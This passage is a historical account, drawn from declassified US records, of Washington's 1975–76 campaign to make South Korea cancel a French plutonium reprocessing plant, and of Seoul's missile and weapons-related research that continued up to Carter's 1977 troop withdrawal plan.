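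Membership also gave Seoul a better argument for reprocessing, since Article IV of the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The State Department (1975) anticipated this argument in a telegram to Sneider on 10 June. Its officials replied that the plant would increase South Korea's weapons potential whatever the motive, and that they needed assurance that Seoul intended to observe the treaty. They also rejected a South Korean claim that the plutonium would not be "weapons grade". They wrote that ordinary reactor plutonium would work in a sophisticated bomb, and even in a simpler one if the builder accepted an uncertain yield.

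### The supplier talks in London

India's test surprised Washington, according to the Korea Economic Institute, a Washington research centre. It also drew attention to the lack of common rules for exporting sensitive nuclear technology. The United States proposed a confidential conference with Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, so that exporters would stop competing for customers by offering weaker safeguards. This was the beginning of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By March 1975, only France had not yet agreed.

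France wanted exporters to deal with sensitive cases privately and in pairs, so the Americans raised South Korea separately with the French and the Canadians around the time of the suppliers' meeting in London in June. The French were more accommodating than Washington had expected. Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative on the IAEA's board, said that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object if South Korea cancelled, provided someone reimbursed Saint-Gobain. The company had spent about $4 million. The Canadians said they were insisting that South Korea get their consent before reprocessing fuel from Canadian-supplied reactors.

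The common rules were weaker than Washington had hoped. France opposed strict controls on reprocessing exports, as did West Germany, which had its own nuclear deal with Brazil. By November the seven governments had agreed to show special restraint in such exports and to encourage plants shared by several countries, but they did not ban sales. South Korea could have bought a plant under these rules, so the United States was demanding more than the treaty or the other exporters required when it asked South Korea not to.

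### Two options in July 1975

On 2 July the State Department sought Kissinger's approval for Sneider to ask Seoul to give up the plant. Sneider would offer support for a shared regional plant and warn that Congress might block the $132 million loan and $117 million in other credits and guarantees for Kori-2. Kissinger's White House staff had wanted a paper that weighed the alternatives. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott complained that the department had instead sent a "lengthy advocacy memorandum" that assumed the dispute could be kept separate from the defence relationship.

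Lodal and Elliott at first asked Kissinger only whether to send the instruction at once or wait for Seoul to accept an American veto over reprocessing American-supplied fuel. Seoul accepted later in July, so they rewrote the paper. In the 24 July version, they asked him whether to keep pressing South Korea or to make no further effort and rely on the NPT, IAEA safeguards and the suppliers' rules.

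Pressing Seoul would use America's special influence, follow up Canada's approach and, if it worked, help the Kori-2 credits through Congress. It might also antagonise the South Koreans and irritate the French. Nobody had worked out who would pay Saint-Gobain. Congress would see a direct American payment as buying France off, and Seoul was already unhappy about cuts in its military aid. Relying on the treaty would avoid these problems, but the plant would go ahead and South Korea's neighbours would assume it was for nuclear weapons.

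Lodal and Elliott made no recommendation, and they were pessimistic about the long term even if the pressure succeeded. South Korea's "basic incentives" for wanting a bomb would remain, and the country could go to another supplier or eventually build a plant of its own. They criticized the State Department's paper for not addressing South Korea's perceived need for long-term nuclear guarantees or "our inability to provide them".

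State Department officials did not really disagree. They had predicted in their July paper that Park would continue the program even if he gave up the plant, though probably more slowly and more secretly, and they thought the delay was worthwhile.

Kissinger turned down the July recommendation. His officials guessed that he was reluctant to put undue pressure on an already uncertain ally. In early August, Habib, Vest and Lord tried again in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. They argued that doing nothing would hurt the alliance more than pressing Seoul would, because Americans would become less willing to defend South Korea if its weapons work kept contradicting its assurances.

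They could also point to deadlines. France was about to submit a safeguards agreement for the plant to the IAEA. Thomas Rees, chairman of the House subcommittee handling the credits, had written that he would probably not support them unless South Korea renounced a plant under its own control. Habib and colleagues thought the chances of South Korean agreement were reasonably good, and this time Kissinger approved the approach. But Seoul refused in September and again on 23 October.

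### The options paper of November 1975

On 18 November, after the second refusal, Habib and Lord sent Kissinger a wider set of choices in *Korean Reprocessing* (1975). They saw an "element of bluff" in Seoul's position and thought Park was betting that Washington would back down.

**Accepting the plant under constraints.** The United States would have the right to enter the plant during construction and operation, and could buy the plutonium and return it only as finished fuel rods. Seoul would limit how much plutonium it processed and kept. In exchange, Washington would move ahead with the Kori-2 credits. American involvement would make the plant partly international, which might reassure Congress.

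But South Korea would still have a plutonium plant, and Washington would have to vouch for a program it distrusted. The officials recalled that the United States had once arranged to inspect Israel's Dimona reactor. Israel restricted the visits so much that the Americans gave them up rather than remain associated with the reactor. Seoul could also repudiate the constraints later. If the presence of American troops kept it from doing so, Washington might have to leave them in South Korea indefinitely.

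Sneider proposed a short moratorium. Washington would ask Park to delay the plant for two or three years while telling him, at least implicitly, that it understood his interest in an eventual weapons option. Park could save face, and the ambassador could discuss Park's fears about losing American nuclear protection. This was the only option that dealt directly with Park's motive, a point on which Lodal and Elliott had found the earlier paper weak.

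Habib and Lord rejected the understanding because it would seem to condone a South Korean bomb, contrary to the spirit of the NPT if not its letter, and would make the plant harder to oppose later. They also worried that Park might use the threat of a weapon to stop American troop withdrawals, or ask for help with missiles, and that a leak could alarm the whole region.

Washington could instead ask for a five-year moratorium on the reprocessing plant, until 1980, and say nothing about weapons. That might delay a South Korean bomb from the early to the mid-1980s without giving it any legitimacy. But Park would have less reason to agree, and he might demand the freedom to proceed afterwards. If he got it, he would have American reactors during the delay and the reprocessing plant at the end.

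Habib and Lord favoured stronger opposition. Washington would again ask Seoul to cancel, this time warning explicitly that it would withdraw the request for the Kori-2 credits and might reduce later nuclear cooperation. Canada would make a parallel appeal. The Americans would also tell France they had concluded that South Korea was running a covert weapons program, and ask the French not to hurry the contract.

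The limits of this option are relevant to later claims that Washington threatened to abandon South Korea. Habib and Lord ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, ending private nuclear trade, and threatening the political and security relationship. In their draft talking points, they did warn that a belief that South Korea could separate plutonium on its own "could seriously affect our political and security relationships", but they named no troops or weapons that Washington would remove.

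Stronger opposition might push South Korea towards French reactors and deprive American firms of a promising market. Seoul could accuse Washington of violating Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Washington could not publish the intelligence that would explain its opposition. South Korean officials had also heard most of the arguments before.

The United States could ask France to cancel its reprocessing sale to South Korea. France had already stopped a similar sale to Taiwan, and American intelligence might persuade it to stop this one too. But France had signed a safeguards agreement with South Korea and hoped to sell it reactors. The request would also reveal American weakness, because the United States would be asking France to stop a project in a country where the United States had far more influence. It would also be relying on evidence it was unwilling to show.

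The State Department's bureaus split over these choices. Its science bureau did not oppose another appeal to Seoul, but if that failed, it wanted to accept the plant under constraints. It argued that a moratorium might be worse because South Korea could claim the right to proceed without restrictions once it ended. The bureau also doubted that Park had definitely decided to build a weapon, and thought he might only be preparing the means to build one later. It saw "a serious question as to how far we can legitimately go" in pressing an NPT member to abandon a small plant with a plausible peaceful use.

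The intelligence bureau replied that Seoul wanted either a bomb or the ability to make one at short notice, and needed the reprocessing plant in either case. This answered the practical objection better than the legal one, since the NPT allows reprocessing under safeguards. In effect, the plant's opponents were arguing that South Korea's intentions and location justified a stricter standard than the treaty's.

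The other bureaus agreed that the United States should object more strongly, but disagreed about how. Habib's East Asian bureau wanted to start with the prime minister, so that Park could reverse himself without a public defeat. The politico-military bureau wanted Sneider to see Park at once, because two attempts to spare him had failed. Only the East Asian bureau wanted to ask France to cancel the sale.

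On 2 December 1975 Kissinger, who was in China with Ford, chose stronger opposition. Sneider would go to the prime minister first and to Park if necessary, while American officials approached Canada and France. Kissinger deferred the moratorium and the other options until he saw the result.

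## The pressure on Seoul, August 1975 to May 1976

American officials had already been pressing Seoul for more than three months when Kissinger chose stronger opposition in December 1975. Ambassador Richard Sneider had discussed the French plant with ministers and scientists. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had raised the NPT with Park on a visit meant mainly as reassurance.

### Schlesinger's warning and the two refusals

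In a *Washington Post* interview in June 1975, Park had said that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the United States removed its "nuclear umbrella", the protection of American nuclear weapons. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, write that the interview shook the White House, which then began to apply substantial pressure. But Washington had already adopted its policy against the program in March, so the interview may have added urgency but did not start the campaign.

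Schlesinger met Park in Seoul on 27 August. South Vietnam had fallen four months earlier, and Park presented a five-year plan to strengthen South Korea's forces. He asked Washington to keep American troops at their current level until the plan was complete, and to leave a substantial number after that. According to the Department of Defense, Schlesinger told him privately that he foresaw "no basic changes over the next five years" in troop numbers, which was more than the Ford administration had explicitly promised. He also told Park that South Korea needed to adhere to the NPT. He warned that an effort to acquire nuclear weapons could undermine the two countries' political relationship, destabilise Northeast Asia and weaken American public support for South Korea.

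Schlesinger gave Park an assurance about troops and a warning about weapons on the same visit. According to the Pentagon's account, he did not make the assurance conditional on Park heeding the warning. His exact words are uncertain because part of the nuclear discussion was still secret when Burr published his collection in 2017. Barnes (1975), a member of the White House staff, judged in *Secretary Schlesinger's Discussions in Seoul* that the trip was highly successful in demonstrating American commitment.

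Sneider was instructed to express "serious concern" about the plant, explain that even a pilot plant could destabilise the region, and warn that Congress would reject the loans for South Korea's next American reactor if the project went ahead. He first saw Choe Hyung-sup, the minister of science and technology, who was surprised by the request and called the plant a "learning tool". Officials at KAERI, which was buying the plant, showed some resentment. Sneider had finished this first round of meetings by 4 September, when he sent the State Department cable *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing Plans* (1975).

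On 8 September Lho Shin-yong, the acting foreign minister, told Sneider that cancelling was "impossible" if South Korea was to keep its credibility with France. He complained that Washington had not answered South Korea's earlier questions about reprocessing. Sneider replied that Seoul was now jeopardising the American loan for the Kori-2 reactor and possibly future support for its nuclear energy program. He called the South Korean response "unequivocally negative" in his report to Washington. He thought the United States might have to use its maximum leverage in a direct confrontation with Park.

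Washington first approached the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon. In October Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, told him how much plutonium the plant could separate in a year. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted. According to a later report by Habib and Lord, he then warned his government that the French contract endangered more than nuclear cooperation.

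His warning did not change the decision. On 23 October Lho told Sneider that his government found it impossible to cancel the contract "at this stage". He expected Washington to "find a way" to keep working with South Korea on nuclear energy, but Sneider said he had serious doubts. American officials believed that Park had been directly involved in the decision, and they saw few signs of dissent among his subordinates, although they had heard that his government was divided.

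### The South Korean case and the American replies

South Korean officials said throughout that the plant was for study. KAERI's leaders called it a training facility, "not a production or pilot plant", where scientists would learn to make fuel elements. They refused anything less than the kind of laboratory they had bought from France. The Americans answered that reprocessing made little commercial sense for a country like South Korea and that the plant could produce enough plutonium for several bombs, whatever its stated purpose.

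Seoul did not always describe the plant the same way. When the Canadian ambassador asked a senior official about it, the official said it would process spent fuel from American-supplied reactors. Sneider told the ambassador that Washington had not agreed to this. The official's description is compatible with the plant being for training, since trainees need some spent fuel to practise on, but it made the plant sound more like part of a working fuel industry.

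South Korea also offered to accept American inspections in addition to the IAEA's, which went beyond what the NPT required. Lee Young White, a science ministry official, made the offer in Washington, and Lho repeated it on 23 October. KAERI's scientists had trained in the United States and spoke English, not French. They told the embassy they would prefer a close relationship with the Americans, which would let them show they were not "cheating". None of this addressed Washington's objection to having any plutonium in South Korea.

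KAERI's leaders also asked whether the United States had the right to bar South Korea from a legitimate part of the nuclear power business. South Korea's membership in the NPT strengthened their case. Habib and Lord acknowledged that many people had expected ratification to make access to this technology easier. Iran and Brazil were making the same argument about their own programs, and about fifteen states without nuclear weapons had small reprocessing facilities or had said they meant to acquire them.

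American officials prepared talking points in November saying that even a plant limited to experiments and under proper safeguards would reinforce doubts about South Korea's intentions. They did not argue that the plant would violate the treaty.

South Korean officials also planned a much larger reprocessing plant to serve the whole region. According to a cable released by the National Security Archive, they envisaged building it in the 1980s with a capacity of 1,500 tons, for about $300 million. They doubted that enough commercial reprocessing would be available elsewhere. European companies required customers to take back the waste, so sending fuel to Europe would not solve the disposal problem and would add the cost and risk of shipping both ways. Japan and Taiwan had trouble finding sites and faced political opposition, while South Korea could store the waste on an isolated island.

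Washington liked the idea of a regional plant but wanted it outside South Korea. In June the State Department (1975) had told Sneider that it would be prudent to plan for a site elsewhere, with full South Korean participation. A leading spokesman for the Japanese nuclear industry had ruled out South Korea as "too risky". The sites under discussion included the Philippines and the Palau Islands, which were then under American administration. In October Hahm proposed making the French plant part of a multinational scheme from the start. The Americans replied that studies had to come first, without assuming a location, and that the French plant was too small to provide useful lessons for those studies.

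The comparison with Japan caused the most resentment. Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France, and Washington had not objected. Unlike South Korea, Japan had not yet ratified the NPT. Officials in Seoul asked why Washington was "singling out" their country, and Choe concluded that the Americans did not trust South Korea. Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

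Ingersoll's side replied to Hahm that Japan had made its plans years earlier, when studies of reprocessing were more optimistic, and had a much bigger nuclear program. They also said that a plant on the Korean peninsula was strategically very different. Sneider made this last point more bluntly on 23 October, telling Lho that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. In South Korea's case, Washington had to consider how China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would react.

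The answer about location was the most convincing, because South Korea's neighbours could have treated the plant as a military threat. Japan's earlier start explains why Washington found it harder to object to the Japanese plant, but not why South Korea should be content without one. None of the answers addressed the complaint that a country inside the treaty was being treated worse than one outside it. American officials also believed that Park had ordered a weapons program, a reason for objecting that they could not fully disclose.

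After the press reported the dispute, Mitsuro Donowaki of the Japanese embassy asked the State Department for a briefing. James Goodby, a State Department official, told him that South Koreans were very conscious of Japan's plant and believed Washington was discriminating against them. Donowaki replied that a real possibility of South Korean nuclear weapons would be a serious problem for Japan. Goodby thought this was a reason for the United States and Japan to support a multinational plant together, but South Korean officials had already found that Tokyo was losing interest in the idea.

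### Credits, fuel and future cooperation

The most specific penalty threatened was the loss of $249 million in Export-Import Bank credits for the Kori-2 reactor. By June, Representative Thomas Rees and Senator Adlai Stevenson had agreed to postpone hearings on the credits, and Rees later warned that he would probably not support them unless Seoul gave up the reprocessing plant. Congress was already holding up the credits before the administration threatened to withhold them.

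In August and September, this allowed Sneider to present Congress as the threat to the loan. Seoul could still hope that the administration would fight for it or that Congress would give way. Under the November plan, Sneider was to say that the administration itself would withdraw its request for the credits if South Korea went ahead, which removed that hope. Cancelling the plant would not guarantee the money, since Congress could still object, but if South Korea kept the plant, it would almost certainly lose the loan.

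As a second penalty, Washington would confirm that it would use the veto Seoul had accepted in July to stop South Korea from reprocessing spent fuel from American reactors. Canada had secured a similar veto over CANDU fuel, so the two vetoes covered every power reactor that South Korea had bought or was close to buying. Even if KAERI built the French plant, it would have almost no fuel it could lawfully reprocess there. A government determined to make a bomb could ignore the vetoes, but only by openly breaking its agreements with both suppliers.

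South Korea could have avoided both penalties by buying reactors from France. French industrialists and South Korean energy officials exchanged visits that autumn to discuss two reactors. Habib and Lord feared that French reactors could replace the American ones planned for Kori-5 and Kori-6, and perhaps even Kori-2. French financing would have made the American credits less important, and France was unlikely to stop South Korea from reprocessing French fuel in a French plant.

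The third penalty was the vaguest. Sneider was to say that going ahead "could seriously affect" future nuclear cooperation between the two governments, including training and technical help. Washington had ruled out breaking its existing fuel contracts, so Kori-1, the reactor South Korea was already building, could still run if Park refused. The Americans were mainly threatening the growth of the country's nuclear industry.

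### What Washington offered in return

Washington's first offer, in August, was to support talks on a multinational reprocessing plant, provided that Japan and other countries in the region agreed that they needed one. This required little of Washington and gave Seoul nothing it could use soon. Sneider said he had offered the South Koreans "constructive carrots", but that these had made no difference.

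By November American officials had a longer list of assistance they would offer South Korea. They would help it make its own low-enriched reactor fuel, give it more access to technology that carried little proliferation risk, train its scientists, and provide enrichment and reprocessing services abroad. They would also broaden cooperation in other sciences and support South Korean interests in a multinational plant in the Far East. KAERI had justified the French plant partly as a way to train people in making fuel elements, so the help with fuel manufacture met one of KAERI's stated needs without producing plutonium.

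These offers were mostly promises to discuss and assist, without contracts or sums of money attached. Seoul's next move was to ask for details.

### Canada and France

Canada had influence over Seoul in late 1975 because South Korea badly wanted the CANDU sale. Choi and Lee write that Canada insisted on cancellation of the French contract as a condition of the sale. Habib and Lord, however, reported in November that the Canadians had not yet asked Seoul directly to cancel. The Canadians had negotiated a veto over reprocessing, and they shared Washington's concerns. Canada appears to have made cancellation a firm condition only in the following two months, after Kissinger approved asking it to approach Seoul itself. *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing; Canadian Approach* (1975), dated 16 December, covers this subject but is heavily redacted.

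KAERI had signed a contract on 12 April 1975 with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN) to build the plant. In September the IAEA certified the safeguards agreement covering it. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) mentions reports that construction at Daejon began that month. But Choi and Lee found that in October SGN was still assembling technicians and organising the design work while it waited for the French government to approve the project. If workers had started at the site, they were probably only preparing it.

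In the summer, French officials had asked only that somebody reimburse the company. In the autumn they repeated that they would accept cancellation, and they promised not to hurry the deal. This removed Lho's argument that Seoul would lose credibility with the French government by cancelling, although SGN still had a commercial interest in the contract.

According to Choi and Lee, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted South Korea to end the contract so that he would not have to. The French atomic energy commission and the prime minister, Jacques Chirac, favoured nuclear exports and belonged to a Gaullist tradition that wanted France to keep its nuclear industry independent of the United States. Giscard would have had to fight them if he had broken the contract at Washington's request, so he delayed his approval and asked Ford to get Seoul to withdraw.

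Choi and Lee connect this delay with France's own requests for American nuclear help. Ford had approved more help with French ballistic missiles in June, but Congress had not yet cleared it. France pressed for that help in October and asked in November about a powerful American computer and advice on missiles. These requests gave Giscard a reason to cooperate, but the evidence for a bargain over South Korea is mainly the timing. He also wanted better relations with Washington generally, and the nuclear exporters had just agreed to restrain sales of reprocessing technology.

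From 10 to 12 December, Joo Jae-yang, KAERI's deputy head, met an SGN representative in Japan and asked why the project had stalled. The representative said President Giscard was withholding authorisation because he feared that South Korea's purposes might not be entirely peaceful, and suggested that Seoul offer assurances. Seoul did so, but the approval still did not come. This account comes from Joo's letter to his minister, so it gives Giscard's reasons only as the company described them. It is consistent with an American cable of 19 December, which reported that the French were seriously considering Washington's approaches.

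### December 1975 and January 1976

American officials took the stronger approach to four senior South Koreans within about five days. On 8 December Sneider spoke to the prime minister, Kim Jong-pil. The next day Philip Habib, the visiting Assistant Secretary of State, met Park and afterwards raised the plant with Park's secretary general, Kim Chong-yom. *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975) records that Habib stressed the importance of the issue and urged cancellation. Kim Chong-yom replied that he had not yet received a report of Sneider's conversation but would consider the American position very carefully.

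On 10 December, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Sneider told the deputy prime minister, Nam Duck-woo, that the purchase would have "very adverse implications". In Washington, Ingersoll called in Hahm again to support Sneider's approaches in Seoul, according to the State Department's *US Department of State Cable, Korean Reprocessing* (1975). Habib's decision to speak to the secretary general, just after a meeting with Park himself, fitted the plan to give Park room to change his mind without having to refuse or retreat in person.

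By mid-December, in the first sign of movement, a vice minister named Yi had asked Sneider for detailed answers about how far the United States would expand peaceful nuclear cooperation if South Korea cancelled the plant. The Diplomat quotes the South Koreans as seeking "concrete information". To officials in Washington, the request could mean that Seoul was seriously reconsidering, or that it wanted to draw the Americans into a long discussion of aid while merely postponing the plant.

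Washington was willing to give Park a way to save face, but it preferred to have his assurance that he would abandon the reprocessing plant before it explained its offer in detail. The State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), the instruction of 19 December, told Sneider not to get drawn into technical talks with lower officials. If Seoul still gave no positive answer, he was to see Park as soon as possible. He could say that once Park decided to cancel, Washington would quickly begin consultations and actively explore commercial fuel-making facilities in South Korea.

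The instruction also protected French interests. American officials were not trying to keep France out of the South Korean market for reactors and ordinary fuel manufacture, and they did not want the French government to suspect a commercial motive. If France lost the reprocessing plant sale, it could still sell South Korea something more profitable. It is unclear who, if anyone, reimbursed Saint-Gobain for what it had spent.

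If Sneider did have to answer Yi, he could add that the basic question was whether South Korea was willing to risk "not only this offer but mutuality of interest" by going ahead despite American misgivings. With Park, he was to rely on his earlier instructions. Burr notes that records of some important meetings that winter were still closed in 2017, so it is hard to know whether Sneider used the new wording or what, if anything, he said to Park.

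By 14 January 1976, Nam had told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards reversing its decision. Sneider reported in a cable, since published by the National Security Archive, that Nam had brought up the plant himself in a meeting about economic matters. American officials were due to visit on 22 January, but Nam expected that Seoul would need more than one round of talks and urged Washington not to push too fast. He said the science minister now recognised that national reprocessing would cost too much, but the government still needed assurances about what the Americans would do in return. Sneider answered that the visit should give Seoul enough reason to cancel the plant at once, and that there would be no follow-up discussions until it did.

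Nam was more worried about Canada. The deadline for signing the CANDU agreement was 26 January, only four days after the Americans were due to arrive. He said the Canadians had at first raised the French plant only mildly but were now much more concerned about it. Nam doubted that they would refuse to sign, but he warned that if they did, there would be a "very severe reaction" in the Blue House and Park's government would hold the United States fully responsible.

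Sneider denied that Washington was behind the Canadian position. He said that Canada had its own parliament to satisfy and competed with the United States for reactor sales, so American pressure would not determine its decisions. His account was at best incomplete, because Kissinger had decided on 2 December to seek a parallel Canadian approach, and the State Department had planned to call in the Canadian ambassador to arrange it. Canada had its own reasons, especially after India's nuclear test, but the timing that alarmed Nam was partly the result of coordination with Washington.

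South Korea cancelled the contract before the end of January. Citing South Korean foreign ministry files, Yoon's *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (2008) reports that Park gave up the plan because of strong American opposition. Choi and Lee, also using South Korean records, give more weight to France, whose president was still withholding approval. By then Seoul was risking the Kori-2 credits and the Canadian reactor for a plant it might never receive. Kissinger later agreed with Allan MacEachen, the Canadian foreign minister, that their countries had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

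American and South Korean officials met in February and June to discuss the additional help. Seoul received some further assistance, but the two governments held no talks on revising their nuclear cooperation agreement. South Korea still needed American consent to reprocess American fuel.

### Did Washington threaten to withdraw the security guarantee?

American officials told South Korean leaders that a nuclear weapons effort could damage the wider relationship, and in the wording they prepared for Sneider, they hinted that the reprocessing plant alone might do so. The documents described here contain no threat to end the 1953 treaty, bring the troops home or remove American nuclear weapons. The declassified record therefore supports a weaker claim than the common account, in which the United States forced Park to choose between the bomb and the alliance.

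Schlesinger's statement in August 1975 was the clearest warning to Park himself before the cancellation, but it was about trying to acquire weapons, not about buying the French plant. Schlesinger presented the loss of American public support as a likely consequence, not as something the administration would bring about. On the same trip, he told Park that he expected American troop numbers to stay about the same for five years.

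In a July 1975 paper from the National Security Archive, State Department officials similarly wrote that the plant, together with the gap between Seoul's assurances and its interest in weapons, could make it harder to sustain domestic support for the security relationship. The November plan expressly excluded threats to that relationship, but its talking points mentioned possible damage to it. Seoul depended on American troops and may have seen little difference between a prediction and a threat. Sneider had told Schlesinger in March that Park expected the Americans to leave within two to four years.

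The wording Washington gave Sneider in December went somewhat further. The phrase "mutuality of interest" covered more than nuclear cooperation, and nobody defined what losing that mutuality would mean. The archive entry for Sneider's meeting with Yi, *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), lists military relations with the United States among the subjects, so Sneider may have raised security more directly than Habib and Lord had intended. However, the instruction of 19 December mentioned no troops, treaty or weapons. The definite penalties were still the credits, the veto on reprocessing and the loss of future nuclear help. In January Sneider refused Nam further talks before cancellation, but his report of the meeting did not mention the guarantee.

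Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* is often cited for the bluntest version of the threat. In that version, Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor, warned the South Korean defence minister, Suh Jyong-chul, in May 1976 that Washington would review the whole range of its relations with Seoul if South Korea insisted on developing nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's official history describes their meeting that month differently. Rumsfeld assured Suh that the United States had no plans to withdraw forces, praised Seoul's decision about nuclear materials, and said that any other outcome would have harmed "the whole spectrum" of relations between the two countries. Suh repeated that South Korea had no plans to acquire nuclear weapons.

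The two versions may describe the same remark, either as a threat or as a comment on a danger that had passed. Either way, Rumsfeld spoke about four months after South Korea cancelled the French contract, so he could not have caused the cancellation. His words may have affected the remaining weapons work. Hayes and Moon, citing the CIA's study, write that Park ended the French negotiations in January to avoid friction in the alliance but did not suspend the weapons program until December.

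South Korea's assessment at the time does not suggest that the country had received an ultimatum. In a security report for 1975, written in the month of the cancellation, the Blue House (1976) acknowledged that the American guarantee to friendly countries had wavered briefly after Vietnam, but concluded from statements by Ford, Kissinger and Schlesinger that the commitment to defend South Korea had not changed. The report is not conclusive, because its writers may not have known about the secret exchanges over the plant or may have had reasons to omit them.

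American military cooperation also continued. In 1976 Seoul asked to replace 421 old tanks with newer American ones. The main objection in the Pentagon was that the sale would leave the US Army short of tanks for a year, but Rumsfeld approved the sale in June. The Pentagon history credits a team of American missile experts, several months after Schlesinger's visit, with helping to convince Park that he did not need the missiles he was seeking. That seems too optimistic, since South Korea's large missile team was still at work in mid-1976.

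## What continued after the cancellation, 1976 to 1982

When South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976, it lost its best prospect of obtaining plutonium, but the weapons work continued. The warhead and missile teams at the Agency for Defense Development (ADD) kept working for most of that year. Park did not suspend Project 890 until December.

Yoon writes that Park dropped his nuclear plans in early 1976, but that account is based on foreign ministry files, which are better evidence of when the French deal ended than of when the work at the ADD ended. The December date, which Hayes and Moon take from the CIA's June 1978 study, is more reliable.

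### What Park suspended and what he kept

Park stopped warhead design, missile development and the search for a reprocessing plant. CIA analysts thought American pressure had mattered, but they also pointed to "the poor performance of the ADD" and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb. Hayes and Moon write that Americans had directly told senior Blue House and cabinet officials that the program threatened the alliance, but do not quote what the Americans said.

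The specialists stayed on. By June 1978 the warhead designers were working on high explosives in the ADD's Warheads Directorate, and the chemical warhead team had switched to researching non-offensive chemical agents. Any army needs high explosives, but CIA analysts noted that an established explosives capability would also help South Korea if it resumed the nuclear weapons program.

In 1976 the government created the Korea Nuclear Fuel Development Institute to take over the reprocessing work from KAERI. In 1977, at American insistence, it ordered the new institute to examine used fuel rods but not to reprocess them. Research shifted to making uranium fuel and reactor parts, which involved no plutonium. Examining used fuel requires heavy shielding and remote handling, so the permitted work preserved some of the skills that reprocessing needs.

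Canada had suspended talks on its research reactor, so South Korea would have had to build its own if it wanted one suited to making bomb plutonium. There is little evidence that it tried. The CIA mentioned continuing research related to heavy-water power reactors, but the findings Hayes and Moon quote describe no plutonium-producing reactor under design or construction.

In June 1978, after what they called a "careful search", the analysts found no evidence that South Korea was designing a nuclear weapon, making parts for one, stockpiling fissile material or currently trying to acquire reprocessing or enrichment. But they thought some lasers South Korea had bought might be the start of a small program in laser isotope separation, which uses finely tuned light to pick out uranium-235. South Korea had shown no interest in the centrifuge or diffusion plants that a country would want for commercial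 fuel, and Hayes and Moon take this as a hint of a weapons motive. Still, a few lasers in a laboratory are far from an enrichment plant, so the purchase doesn't contradict the analysts' finding on enrichment.

The CIA had missed the first two years of the program, so its failure to find design work in 1978 does not prove that there was none. But by then its analysts knew the ADD's internal structure and even the chemistry of its rocket propellant, so they would probably have noticed a large effort.

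### The missile

Missile work resumed in September 1977, when the ADD received permission to go on extending the range of its modified Nike Hercules.

The missile engineers had more to build on than the warhead designers. By May 1976 they had nearly finished an initial design that kept only the control surfaces and part of the hydraulic system of the American original. Washington had opposed the sale of a Lockheed propellant plant, so the ADD bought the manufacturing technology from a French company. In mid-1976 its engineers fired scaled-down motors on a test stand and confirmed that they could cast a modern solid propellant. They put better electronics in the missile itself rather than modify its tracking radar with American technology, because that would "run too high a risk of exposing the program".

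American officials got the ADD to accept a maximum range of 180 kilometres and a maximum warhead weight of 440 kilograms. These limits did not rule out a nuclear missile. Pyongyang was still within range, and the simple warhead the CIA expected, with a yield of up to 20 kilotons, might have only just met the weight limit. The range limit mattered more for distant targets such as Sinuiju, on the Chinese border.

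The ADD began test-firing the missile in April 1978 and launched it publicly that September. The CIA's analysts thought the ADD had no plan to deploy this version and wanted "to demonstrate—or give the illusion of" an ability to build long-range missiles. They thought it hoped Park would then approve one with a range of 300 to 500 kilometres, well beyond the agreed limit, for about 1985. The ADD's record gave the analysts reason for suspicion, but its engineers had flown a heavily redesigned missile only four years after Park started the program.

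In August 1979, Anthony Beilenson, a California congressman, wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that South Korea had obtained drawings, specifications and some equipment from the Atlas Centaur program. The Atlas Centaur was an American space rocket developed from an intercontinental missile, and Hayes and Moon give its range as 8,000 kilometres. Beilenson was passing on what others had told him, and it is not known what Vance did about it. Even if the claim was accurate, the drawings would have been of limited use to the ADD, because the Atlas burned liquid fuel and the ADD's experience was with solid fuel.

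### What the CIA thought Park wanted

The CIA judged that Park had stopped trying to build a bomb for the time being but wanted to be able to resume, in effect a policy of nuclear latency. Its analysts saw in Seoul "no perception of immediate needs or opportunities" for acquiring nuclear weapons. They wrote that South Korean leaders tolerated the remaining research because it "keeps Seoul's options open" without committing them to anything.

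Park had also tightened his control over nuclear research. After the suspension he put Oh Won-chol in charge of overhauling it, and Oh made the institutes seek cabinet approval for their projects. The researchers got permission for little of what they wanted to do. But many planners at the ADD, and some at KAERI and in the armed forces, still believed that South Korea might eventually need nuclear weapons to defend itself.

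The obstacle was still obtaining plutonium. South Korea had committed to nearly five gigawatts of light-water reactors, financed largely with American credits, and their spent fuel offered an easier route to a bomb than enrichment. But no foreign supplier would now sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, so KAERI would have had to build its own. The American and Canadian vetoes still applied, and the analysts thought diverting even a few fuel assemblies carried a high risk of detection.

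They expected future decisions to depend above all on how much Seoul trusted the security guarantee and how threatening North Korea appeared. By the time they wrote this, an American president had spent more than a year giving Seoul new reasons to doubt the guarantee.

### Carter's plan to withdraw American troops

Jimmy Carter had promised during his 1976 campaign to bring American troops home from South Korea. He took office in January 1977, about a month after Park suspended the weapons program. Within a week he ordered his officials to plan the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons as well, and began a review of Korea policy that was to consider South Korea's "nuclear intentions" and its efforts to acquire advanced missile technology. His administration was studying whether South Korea might still want a bomb while preparing to remove much of the protection that had made one seem unnecessary.

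According to the chronology in the North Korea International Documentation Project's *The Carter Chill* (2013), Carter wrote in a note to his advisers on 5 March 1977 that "American forces will be withdrawn". On 5 May he ordered one brigade to leave by the end of 1978 and all ground forces to leave by 1981 or 1982, while the air force would stay. The Heritage Foundation's *Withdrawal of U.S. Ground Forces from Korea* (1977) put the number of ground troops at about 32,000.

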